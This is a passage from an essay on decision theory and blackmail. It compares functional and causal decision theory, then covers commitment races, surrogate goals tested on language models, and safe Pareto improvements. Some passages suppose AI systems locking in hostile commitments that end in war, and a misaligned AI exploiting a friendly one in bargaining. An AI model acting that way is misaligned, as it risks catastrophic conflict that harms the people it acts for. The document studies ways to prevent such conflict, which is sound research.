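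MacAskill had heard this proposal before he published, and he objected to it with an example. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. If you maximised expected utility by your earlier beliefs, it seems you would order avocado, which is absurd.

Demski's answer is convincing. We evaluate policies from the earlier standpoint, and "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado regardless" even by the earlier beliefs. Waiting to see is usually the best policy, but exceptions include cases where a predictor forecasts your response.

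The gambler is a less apt comparison, because a gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen, while a target who has received the letter can still pay. The target is more like a gambler who has lost and could leave without paying. Vaniver, a commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a bet. A predictor offers a coin flip that wins you $2 or loses you $1. Nobody can make you pay if you lose, but the predictor pays you for a win only if she predicts that you would have paid for a loss. Someone who pays after losing gains 50 cents per flip on average, whereas someone who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs keeps the dollar after losing and so never collects anything after winning.

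Several other commenters under the critique made the same point with Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will rescue him only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. Paying gains him nothing once they arrive, so under Guaranteed Payoffs he should keep his money, and a driver who foresees this will leave him in the desert.

These cases show how many choices the principle rules out as irrational, and someone who found it obvious in Bomb may doubt it in the traveller's case. But they don't refute it, because MacAskill can treat the traveller as he treats the blackmail target, and say that it is good to be someone who pays the driver but still irrational to pay her.

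### Could the target be a simulation?

Heighn (2021), in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, also accepts that FDT takes Left and calls this the right decision. The main argument, which comes from Demski, is that an agent who would take Left virtually never sees a bomb there. Heighn wants a theory that gives an agent, especially an artificial one, the most utility over its lifetime, and is willing to accept strange acts in very rare situations to get it.

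The 2025 defence goes further. MacAskill had written that the agent takes Left knowing what will happen, but Heighn denies that the agent knows this. As in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation, and if it is, taking Left leads to an empty box.

Heighn illustrates the point with a coin flip. You wake up in one of two identical white rooms, depending on how the coin landed. You can take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking whether you should take it if the coin landed tails is no use, because you cannot tell that it did. Heighn thinks MacAskill's question about Bomb is mistaken in the same way.

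This defence does not cover every predictor. A commenter proposed that the predictor might analyse the agent's brain instead of simulating it. FDT would still recommend Left, but there would be no simulated agent to confuse with the real one. A blackmailer who knows her target well would pose the same problem.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave two more objections in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, posted on 29 June 2026. The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows he is not the simulation. The second is that a self-interested agent who was the simulation would have no reason to care what happened to the person outside it.

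The second objection is serious, and Wei Dai had already conceded something like it in the comments under MacAskill's critique. Someone who cares only about himself can reason that if he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference to him, because the simulation ends as soon as he chooses. If he is the real person, taking Left will kill him. So he takes Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another commenter replied that such a person would have wanted to bind himself to Left before he opened his eyes. Dai answered that the person could still point out that he had not done so, and Dai was not sure how to respond to that.

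Dai thinks this matters little for artificial agents, since nobody has to give them selfish values. It matters more for a human target who fears for his own reputation and career and who, by the same reasoning, should pay.

Vladimir Nesov gives a more radical version of the defence in the comments under Heighn's earlier post. He argues that a thought experiment of this kind should not assume the situation is real, because the agent's choice helps to determine whether the situation ever occurs or exists only in the predictor's reasoning. When a commenter put a similar idea about blackmail to Schwarz, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

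### Whether the rival theories can keep the principle

Bentham's Bulldog argues that Bomb is one of countless similar cases. In another, everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor works out, with 99.9% accuracy, whether you would painfully cut off your own leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. She wakes you only if she expects you to do it. FDT then recommends cutting off your leg thirty years later, although refusing can no longer affect whether you were woken. Bentham's Bulldog says the same about a demand for $100. It is better "timelessly" to be someone who refuses, but once the threat has arrived, you are paying $100 to avoid having your life ruined.

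A defender of FDT can accept these verdicts and ask whether the alternatives are any better. That is the strategy of *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a blog post that regards Bomb as the familiar disagreement with more gruesome stakes. It considers three plausible principles:

- If you would prefer one act to another whichever way some fact turned out, and your choice does not affect that fact, you should prefer it now.
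- You should not choose an option that forces a worse result on you than another option would let you secure.
- If you are certain what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the better result.

Given two standard assumptions about preferences and enough suitable cases, no theory can satisfy all three principles. EDT violates the first by recommending only one box in Newcomb's problem, and FDT violates the third, which is close to Guaranteed Payoffs. The post adapts a case from the philosopher Jack Spencer to show that CDT violates the second.

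There are three boxes, and the third always contains $40. If a highly accurate predictor expects the agent to take the third box, she puts $50 in each of the other two. If she expects the agent to take one of those two, she leaves that one empty and puts $100 in the other. The first two boxes therefore hold $100 between them whatever she predicts, so at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more. An agent who follows CDT takes that one instead of the $40, and almost always finds it empty.

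Suppose the agent can either take a sure $10 or enter a room and play this game, and the predictor makes her forecast only after the agent enters. A CDT agent foresees what would happen in the room and takes the $10, although anyone is free to walk in and pick up $40.

The agent loses $30 because he cannot count on his later self to take the third box. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* describes this as part of a general pattern in which CDT treats an agent's future self as a separate person to plan around, and always lets the later point of view prevail. It questions why the later view should prevail, since both selves are the same person and the earlier view usually leaves that person better off. A defender of paying can reply that only the later self has the letter and makes the choice. That seems to be the real point of disagreement, and the three principles do not resolve it.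 They do show that Guaranteed Payoffs cannot count against FDT merely because it is plausible, since every available theory has to reject something plausible.

The post attributes to the philosopher David Gauthier the intermediate view that it is rational to keep a commitment unless keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had never made it. Gauthier would take only one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the committed agent gets the million, but would pay the $100 in Bomb. A target who had committed himself to refusing and then received a threat would, as in Bomb, be worse off keeping the commitment than if he had never made it, so on this view he should pay. But a blackmailer who could foresee this would not be much deterred by the commitment.

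By July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* was describing the debate as an impasse, even though both sides agree that a target should bind himself to refuse if he can do so before the threat.

### Do refusers do better?

Defenders of FDT often appeal to results as a seemingly neutral test, but the comparison depends on which agents we count. Take Schwarz's case again, with ruin at $100,000, and suppose a million people would pay and a million would refuse. The blackmailer threatens everyone in the first group and, by mistake, one person in the second.

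| | Average loss among those she threatens | Average loss among the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would pay | $1 | $1 |
| People who would refuse | $100,000 | $0.10 |

Both columns are correct. Schwarz says that followers of CDT fare "dramatically better" among people who face the choice, but grants that followers of FDT fare better in another sense, because they face it less often. An engineer who wanted an agent with the best lifetime results would look at the second column.

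Neither column is a neutral test. The first leaves out everyone whose policy protected them, and any deterrent looks wasteful if we count only its failures. The second shows which policy to adopt before the blackmailer makes her forecasts, but people who favour paying already agree about that. In a 2019 reply to a commenter, Schwarz proposed comparing how well the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that measure, though Schwarz added that he could not prove it was the better test.

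MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between comparing what agents gain over their lives, what they would gain on average if they faced one problem repeatedly, and how they do in possible worlds other than their own. The lifetime comparison depends on what the world is like. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope that their child followed something else. The best procedure for a human being also wouldn't look much like FDT or CDT, since nobody could do the calculations. Heighn replies that this only shows we need an approximation.

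Defenders of FDT can't rely on raw averages either. Bentham's Bulldog uses an old example in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to be ill. Followers of EDT avoid smoking because it would be evidence that they have the lesion, and on average they are healthier than everyone else. FDT recommends smoking, since abstaining doesn't remove the lesion. Its defenders must therefore say that differences between groups count only if they depend on the output of the agent's procedure. They are then using their own theory to decide what counts as doing well.

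Schwarz also describes a case where FDT seems to do worse than CDT by any reasonable measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT recommends having them. A follower of CDT in his place would stay childless and be happier.

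One commenter objected that the father cannot have been in the same position, because his existence did not depend on the choice in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs some reason to believe that the choices were the same. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair, since the man's existence depends on his own theory's recommendation only if he follows FDT.

### Which problems are fair

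Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best on "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, as Heighn says, a critic could make any theory look bad by imagining a tyrant who tortures its followers.

Schwarz asks what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "depends". If the outcome only has to be correlated with the choice, EDT will often do better. If it has to depend causally on the choice, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings also depend on what is already in the box. FDT needs a kind of dependence between these two, and Schwarz knows of no independent reason to prefer it.

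Blackmail raises the same question of fairness. Someone who accepts FDT can call Mechanical Blackmail fair, because whether the threat comes depends on how the target would respond. This argument needs the phrase "or would do", because a refuser whom the blackmailer leaves alone benefits from a response he never gives. A causal decision theorist will reply that the target's loss also depends on a program that was running before he chose.

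Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which makes followers of CDT rich. A defender of FDT can exclude this case because it rewards people for their choice in a different dilemma, but that requires a rule for where one dilemma ends and the next begins. We could treat a blackmailer's forecast and her target's response as two stages of one problem, or we could treat the response as a separate problem, with the forecast as part of its history. In the second case, refusers' reward also comes from outside the problem.

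Demski gives a more exact definition using the game trees of standard game theory. A tree shows what an agent might observe, what it could do at each point, and what would follow. It records choices but not the reasoning behind them, so no one in the tree can punish an agent just for using a particular decision theory. For a single agent, the policy with the highest expected value from the top of the tree is well defined, and UDT selects it.

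That answers the charge of vagueness for problems simple enough to draw as a tree. But as Demski says, CDT also requires the agent's choice to be the best one from the point in the tree that the agent has reached. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to impose that requirement on a target who has received a threat.

### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) wanted to settle the matter by experiment instead of philosophical argument. The study has no blackmail game, but it includes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure.

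Topper simulated 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half following FDT. In each generation, every agent played 100 rounds against a predictor with 99% accuracy, for prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. The program then copied 1% of the agents, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also reassigned 0.1% of the agents to a random type.

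On these figures, an FDT agent expects 9,910 per round and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT agents quickly took over, even when the whole population started with CDT, because the random reassignments supplied the first few FDT agents. Topper then drew the prizes at random and let the predictor's accuracy fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. FDT soon dominated in three of the first six runs. When the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too close together, FDT agents also take both boxes, so neither type has an advantage.

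A second game, a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, tested a cruder kind of prediction. In this game each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Before choosing, each agent received a signal about the other's type. When the signals were 90% accurate, FDT agents cooperated if they thought they were playing each other, and could expect 6.8 points per game in the first generation, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents. At 60% accuracy or below, FDT agents behaved like CDT agents, but about 65% was enough for them to spread eventually.

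The simulation uses the whole-group measure by design, so it counts every round, including the many in which a CDT agent found the larger box empty. If Topper had counted only the rounds in which an agent saw both boxes full, CDT agents would have earned 11,000 each time and FDT agents 10,000. Neither Schwarz nor MacAskill needs to dispute the result, because both accept that a disposition can be profitable even when the act it leads to is irrational.

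In a blackmail version, refusers would presumably also spread whenever the blackmailer's error rate was below the break-even point. But this kind of selection depends only on what agents do, whatever their reasons. A follower of CDT who was too proud to pay would spread just as fast, so Schwarz doubts that evolution would have had to produce anything like FDT.

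## The case that refusal is not enough: blackmailers can commit too

Topper's simulation let the agents evolve but kept the predictor fixed. The standard blackmail cases also fix one side's rule in advance, by stipulating that the blackmailer threatens only the people she expects to pay. But a blackmailer need not follow that rule. She could commit to threatening everyone and carrying out the threat against anyone who refuses.

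By the break-even rule, a target should pay a blackmailer who threatens refusers as often as payers, and this holds under FDT and UDT as well as CDT and EDT. The argument for refusing therefore works only if the blackmailer adapts to the target's policy, which the standard cases assume.

### The Blackmail Equation

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) makes the opposite assumption. It reports a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, in which a baron blackmails a countess over their affair. If she pays, she loses 10 units of utility and he gains 10. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. The table lists his payoff first.

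| | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The blackmailer acts after the target has decided, so he can plan a response to each decision she might make. Armstrong calls such a plan a tactic, and there are four of them:

| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her payoff: pay / refuse | Her choice | Result (him, her) |
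|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | keep silent | −110 / 0 | refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | −110 / −100 | refuse | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | keep silent | keep silent | −10 / 0 | refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | keep silent | reveal | −10 / −100 | pay | 10, −10 |

To choose a tactic, he imagines adopting each one and asks what she would do if she knew about it. Only the last gives her good reason to pay, so it is the only one that earns him anything. He commits to it, she pays, and the affair stays secret.

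This reasoning doesn't depend on how much carrying out the threat would hurt the baron. Armstrong has him consider adding that he will also burn down his palace and boil himself in tar. If he can commit to this and the target believes him, the addition does him no harm, because she pays and he never has to do it. The selective blackmailer of the earlier cases held back because failed threats would hurt him, but the baron expects none of his threats to fail.

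Now suppose the target first commits to refusing whatever the blackmailer does, and he knows this when he chooses a tactic. He loses 100 if he chooses blackmail or blabbermouth, and nothing if he chooses either of the other two tactics. Both of those lead to silence, so silence is his best reply. The payoffs are the same as before and both parties reason just as well, but she ends with 0 instead of −10 because he adapts to her policy rather than she to his.

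The first commenter under Armstrong's post asked what would stop the countess from committing never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins. Her commitment helps only if the blackmailer learns of it before he makes his own, since once he is committed, she loses 100 by refusing and 10 by paying.

The first commenter also suggested a subtler policy. The target could refuse any blackmailer who would not have threatened her had he been certain she would refuse. She would pay one who would have threatened her anyway, unless someone had deliberately made him that way to exploit this exception. Without that last condition, blackmailers would have a reason to commit themselves to threatening regardless. But to apply it, the target has to know how her blackmailer came to be committed, and she is unlikely to learn that from a letter.

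If he commits to blackmail and she commits to refusing, each before learning of the other's commitment, he reveals the affair and both lose 100. This can happen even if neither is careless. If he assigns probability r to her having committed to refusing, committing to blackmail is worth 10 × (1 − r) − 100 × r to him, which is positive when r is below 1/11, or about 9%. By the break-even rule, refusing is better for her if fewer than 10% of the blackmailers who would threaten a payer would also threaten a refuser.

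Suppose the blackmailer and his victim each put the relevant figure at 5%. He expects to gain 4.5 by committing to the threat, and she expects to lose half as much by refusing as by paying. He therefore commits to the threat, she commits to refusing, and the affair becomes public.

### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a superior epistemic vantage. An agent holds it over another when his choice can depend on hers, hers cannot depend on his in the same way, and both know this. The target may work out what the blackmailer will do, but she then has to treat his tactic as fixed and choose the best reply. He chooses the tactic knowing she will do this.

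Armstrong sketches the two agents as programs that can read each other's code. The blackmailer's program first checks that the target would accept his behaviour as fixed. It then runs her program on each of the four tactics and keeps the most profitable one. The target's program works out his tactic, takes it as given, and either pays or refuses, whichever loses less. Armstrong admits that the programs are incomplete, since they do badly against other kinds of agents and may run forever.

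Two agents cannot both hold this vantage over each other, because each would have to be right that the other takes his choice as given. But a third party can hold it over the blackmailer. In Armstrong's example, the countess's brother is an archduke who will shoot the baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair. If the baron accepts this as fixed, he keeps quiet.

Armstrong remarks that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is in the same position. Her rule for filling box B depends on what the agent will do, and the agent must take that rule as given. He cannot adopt a policy such as "take both boxes if she uses this rule, and only box B if she does not" in the hope of making her change it.

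In Mechanical Blackmail, the target has the strategic advantage even though the blackmailer also makes a forecast, because she treats his policy as fixed and uses her forecast to find her best reply to it. Someone who thinks a target should refuse therefore has to explain why the target would also have this advantage outside the stipulated cases. The forecast alone cannot be the reason, since a good forecaster may already have committed to a policy of her own.

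### Commitment races

If the advantage goes to whoever commits first, each side has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 under the name "commitment races", and the usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. These payoffs come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*:

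| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If a driver throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver, he gets 1 by swerving and −9 by going straight. He therefore swerves, and she gets 5. He had the same incentive to throw out his own wheel first.

Suppose neither driver can see the other's car clearly. If a driver thinks the other will dare with probability p, daring has an expected payoff of 5 − 14p and swerving has one of 3 − 2p, so daring is better when p is below 1/6. At p = 10%, daring gives 3.6 and swerving gives 2.8. If both drivers estimate p at 10%, both throw out their steering wheels and get −9.

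An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time, because a commitment works if the other agent takes it into account when deciding. The other agent can learn about the commitment without any message, by reasoning about who is likely to make it. Kokotajlo argues that this makes thinking hazardous. An agent that works out what its rival will demand may find that yielding is now its best choice, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought very much. The resulting commitments are worse than those it would have made with more time.

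Commitments can be disastrous even when each side means only to protect itself. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above a fair share as bullying, and the other uses a different formula for the fair share. Years later they meet, each makes what it considers a reasonable demand, and their commitments lock them into a war.

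The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler case in its research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each takes a while to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could add an escape clause that drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But such a clause invites the other to demand more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

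### Whether updatelessness prevents the race

UDT seems to remove the need to commit in a hurry. A UDT agent follows the policy that is best from an earlier standpoint, so it can wait until the bargaining begins, think carefully, and then do whatever a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, accepts part of this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). If an agent can decide this way, and others believe that it does, it will avoid ill-considered commitments. For example, it won't go to war merely because it failed to think of an impartial way to divide the spoils.

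The race to commit remains even between agents who have considered every possibility in advance. In Chicken, if an updateless driver would swerve on learning that the other had committed to daring, the other has a reason to commit. So her policy may be to dare regardless. If the other driver is updateless too, he has the same reason to ignore her commitment. Neither then responds to the other, and DiGiovanni points out that this puts them back in the original game, where both move at once. Each will dare if they initially believe the other is likely enough to swerve, and these prior beliefs may not match.

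The same applies to the baron and the countess. An updateless target will refuse if she thinks 5% of such blackmailers would threaten a refuser, but will pay if she thinks 20% would. An updateless blackmailer commits to the threat if he thinks more than 10 in 11 targets would give in. UDT specifies how each should act on these estimates but doesn't make the estimates agree, so it can't guarantee that nobody will threaten a target who follows it.

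Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory of updateless agents, describes the difficulty as a trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns about another agent can avoid a crash, but the other agent can exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information preserves its bargaining power but risks the crash. How much it should respond to such information depends on its beliefs about whom it will meet, and it has to decide before learning whether those beliefs are right.

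Yudkowsky objects to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. On his view, an updateless agent can learn anything it likes, because for such an agent learning just means responding to news as its earlier self would have wanted. Information harms agents who abandon a good policy when they hear it, which an updateless agent doesn't do.

Soto agrees with this description and withdraws the language of fear, but thinks the problem remains. An earlier self still has to decide which later facts may influence the action, and different earlier selves will decide differently. This seems right. Yudkowsky's answer shows that an updateless agent will not regret its policy by the standards of its own prior, but two agents can both meet that condition and still crash.

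Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will automatically solve the problem. A machine that can beat any human at Go will keep beating humans as it improves, but beating a copy of itself never gets easier. Bargaining may be like playing the copy, since each improvement that helps agents find agreements may also help them find ways to get a little more for themselves.

### Refusing to reward whoever commits first

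Yudkowsky's main reply concerns how a sensible agent would treat an early commitment. Suppose you and another agent must divide $10. One of you proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, you both get nothing. You think $5 each is fair, but the other agent announces an unbreakable commitment to take $6 or leave you both with nothing.

Accepting would reward the commitment, and always refusing would lose you $4 every time. Yudkowsky's answer is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other agent then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, which is no better than asking for the fair share. You would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, with the same result. Committing earlier does not help the other agent, because your response does not depend on when it commits.

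Yudkowsky therefore thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to anyone who appears committed. He also finds it suspicious that the agent who thinks least would win such a race. He began working on his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to betray each other in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggests being similarly doubtful of a theory in which whoever moves first takes $9 and the other can only accept $1.

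The same method works for blackmail. As in the basic case, a threat is unprofitable when the target pays with a probability below c/(c + d), where c is what the blackmailer loses by carrying it out. For the countess, this threshold is 10/11. If she pays slightly less often than that, a blackmailer who foresees it gains nothing by committing.

Her policy also protects her if he is already committed. She pays about ten times in eleven and suffers exposure about once in eleven, for an average loss of about 18. That is worse than the 10 she would lose by always paying, but far better than the 100 by always refusing. The method depends on the blackmailer losing a lot when a threat fails. If he loses nothing, she can deter him only by refusing every time.

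DiGiovanni thinks this sort of policy is sensible but does not solve the problem. It removes the incentive to demand too much only if the other side takes it into account. To avoid being exploited, the agent adopts the policy without waiting to see what the other side has chosen. The other side may reason in the same way. If it expects most agents to give in to a fixed demand, it may commit to a large one without ever looking at the policy meant to deter it.

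The alternative is to hope that nearly all capable agents independently settle on the same fair policy. DiGiovanni doubts this too. Agents may have to bargain long before they are as capable as they could be, and two agents who accept the same decision theory can still differ in how they model a situation or what they take as evidence. No way of bargaining works best against everyone, because what works depends on the other agent. The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is also imperfect, because players in that game can agree on a better outcome and need only a way to reach it, while players in Chicken disagree about which outcome to aim for.

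Another difficulty is that the 5/6 rule requires a view of what split is fair. For agents who disagree about this, Yudkowsky proposes that each list outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both agents, but the agent making the list loses more than the other. With utilities written as (me, you), a list might begin (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The two lists should meet unless the agents' ideas of fairness are very far apart. The result is wasteful but better than a fight, and neither agent gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness.

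DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in the procedure. Suppose a misaligned AI is negotiating with a friendly one, is confident that the friendly AI will back down, and does not much mind a fight. It opts out because it expects that if it accepted the procedure, the friendly AI would no longer fear a costly conflict and would ask for more. The friendly AI could promise not to ask for more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the misaligned AI had opted out, which is hard to verify.

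Neither side of this dispute claims to have a complete answer. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he does not know how to resolve a basic structural problem. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects mainly to how confidently others predict this.

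### Surrogate goals

Some researchers have tried to reduce the damage when nobody yields, setting aside the question of who should. Tobias Baumann proposed one such approach, the surrogate goal, in 2017. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a person gives to an agent acting for him, chosen so that others will threaten that goal instead of something he cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of a businessman whose competitor tells his AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. He has told his agent to care about her burning $100 exactly as much as about her spending $100 on such advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if it fails, he loses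 nothing.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost the target $500 and bring the blackmailer $500, that the advertisements would cost him $2,000, and that his agent gives in to 80% of threats like this one.

| | Threat to advertise | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer's average gain | 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $100 = $380 | 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $100 = $380 |
| Target's average loss | 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $800 | 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $0 = $400 |

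The arrangement leaves the blackmailer no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it, and it halves the target's average loss. But he still leaves the market as often as before. A surrogate goal removes the harm from failed threats but does nothing about the demand, so it can only supplement a policy on blackmail, not replace one. It can, however, be adopted without first deciding whether the target should give in.

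The arrangement works only if the blackmailer believes that the agent really cares about the burned money. If she suspects that it will ignore the new threat because its owner is safe, she will go back to the old one. With the figures above, she is also indifferent between the two threats, so she might make the harmful one anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that the agent could break the tie by giving in slightly less often to threats against the original goal. But a blackmailer who has not noticed the surrogate goal would then meet more resistance, which makes the original harm more likely.

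They tested whether language models can hold a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured how often a model gave in to each. In one method, they explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one. Another method used three prompts. The first asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, the second translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and the third asked for a response to the translation without mentioning surrogate goals. They also fine-tuned models to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

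The three-step method and fine-tuning worked about equally well, and both matched the model's ordinary responses far more closely than the simple instruction did. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects in other tasks, which included more than a thousand scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Some models also gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones until the researchers told them not to. More importantly, the tests measured only how the target responds. They show that an agent can be made to treat the two threats alike, but a surrogate goal protects its owner only if real blackmailers recognise this and switch to the surrogate threat.

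### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, call safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. Two people can therefore both accept it even if they cannot agree on who would have won the dispute.

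In their model, the original players hand a game over to representatives whose judgement they trust. The players can tell the representatives to play as well as they can, or jointly tell them to consider only some of the available moves and to value the outcomes differently. The players don't know how the representatives will play and don't assign probabilities to it. They assume only that a representative never chooses a move if another is better whatever the other side does, and that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption lets the players compare games without predicting the result of either.

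Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the game of Chicken above by adding a third move for the second driver, conceding. If he concedes, he gets 0 and the first driver gets 8, whatever the first driver does. He would never choose this, since swerving always gives him at least 1. But it produces the largest total payoff, and the drivers can make use of that.

They agree not to drive yet. Each privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have bound themselves in advance to act on the result as follows:

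| What the papers say | What they do | Payoffs | Payoffs in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| dare, swerve | dare and concede, then the first driver pays 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| swerve, dare | the same, but the first driver pays 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| swerve, swerve | the same, but the first driver pays 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| dare, dare | crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

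Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Halving every payoff and adding a constant doesn't change which gamble is better for someone who maximises expected utility, so each driver should write down whatever they would have done on the road. Daring is still the better choice if the other driver dares less than one time in six. No outcome leaves anyone worse off than before, and each driver loses 2 instead of 9 in a clash.

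In plain Chicken, without the extra move, neither the method in Oesterheld and Conitzer's original paper nor payments between the drivers can produce a safe improvement, because every outcome except the crash already gives the largest possible total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can help. The drivers sell him a contract that pays 24 if "dare" is written on both papers. If that happens, they choose an outcome worth 6 between them instead of crashing and pay him 24, which leaves them with −9 each, the same as in a crash.

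If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, the contract pays out one time in 36 and is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, to the buyer. The drivers split the price and keep it whatever happens. This can raise their combined expected payoff from 5⅓ to 6, the same as if nobody ever crashed. A similar arrangement exists for almost any game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed, provided that someone outside the game thinks a bad outcome is possible.

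The assumptions are demanding. The players must be able to bind themselves to the written result and transfer utility to each other or the buyer without loss, and the buyer must have no influence on how they play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tried several methods on random two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine moves per player. Payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because money can move the gains from one player to the other.

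### Whether each side would accept an improvement

The whole approach has a problem when several safe improvements are available and each side prefers a different one, because the two sides then have a new bargaining problem in place of the old one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that act through programs and can read each other's code.

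In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first assistant's owner prefers slot 1 and the second's prefers slot 2. Each of these slots is worth 3 to the owner who prefers it and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite because it expects the other to yield.

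DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation clause. Each program works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands. If the result is wasteful, and both programs have a clause that specifies the same better outcome, they choose that outcome. Otherwise they act as they would have without the clause. In the example, the programs could meet in slot 3 instead of clashing over slots 1 and 2.

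An agent loses nothing by including the clause as long as others do not treat it worse for doing so. Under that assumption, every player has some renegotiation program that it finds at least as good as the program it would otherwise have used. To choose among improvements, each program specifies a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. This set can depend on the other's program, and the two choose from the overlap. The second result is that, under a similar assumption about punishment, each player does at least as well as in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

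In other words, each player does at least as well as they would by giving in completely. In Chicken, each gets at least 1 instead of −9. For the baron and the countess, the efficient outcomes are that she pays and he keeps quiet, or that neither does anything. If they both commit and the theorem's assumptions hold, he gets at least 0 and she gets at least −10, instead of −100 each.

An agent can offer this much without encouraging the other side to hold out, because the other side gains no more from the fallback than it could have had by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee cannot be raised in general. In any game where the players' interests partly conflict, there are beliefs under which the players do no better.

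Such a guarantee is useful to a target who may have misjudged the blackmailers and may face one who has already committed. It adds nothing for a target who is certain he can deter them all. But the theorem also assumes that both sides submit their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code exactly, and none of these conditions holds for a person who has received a blackmail letter.

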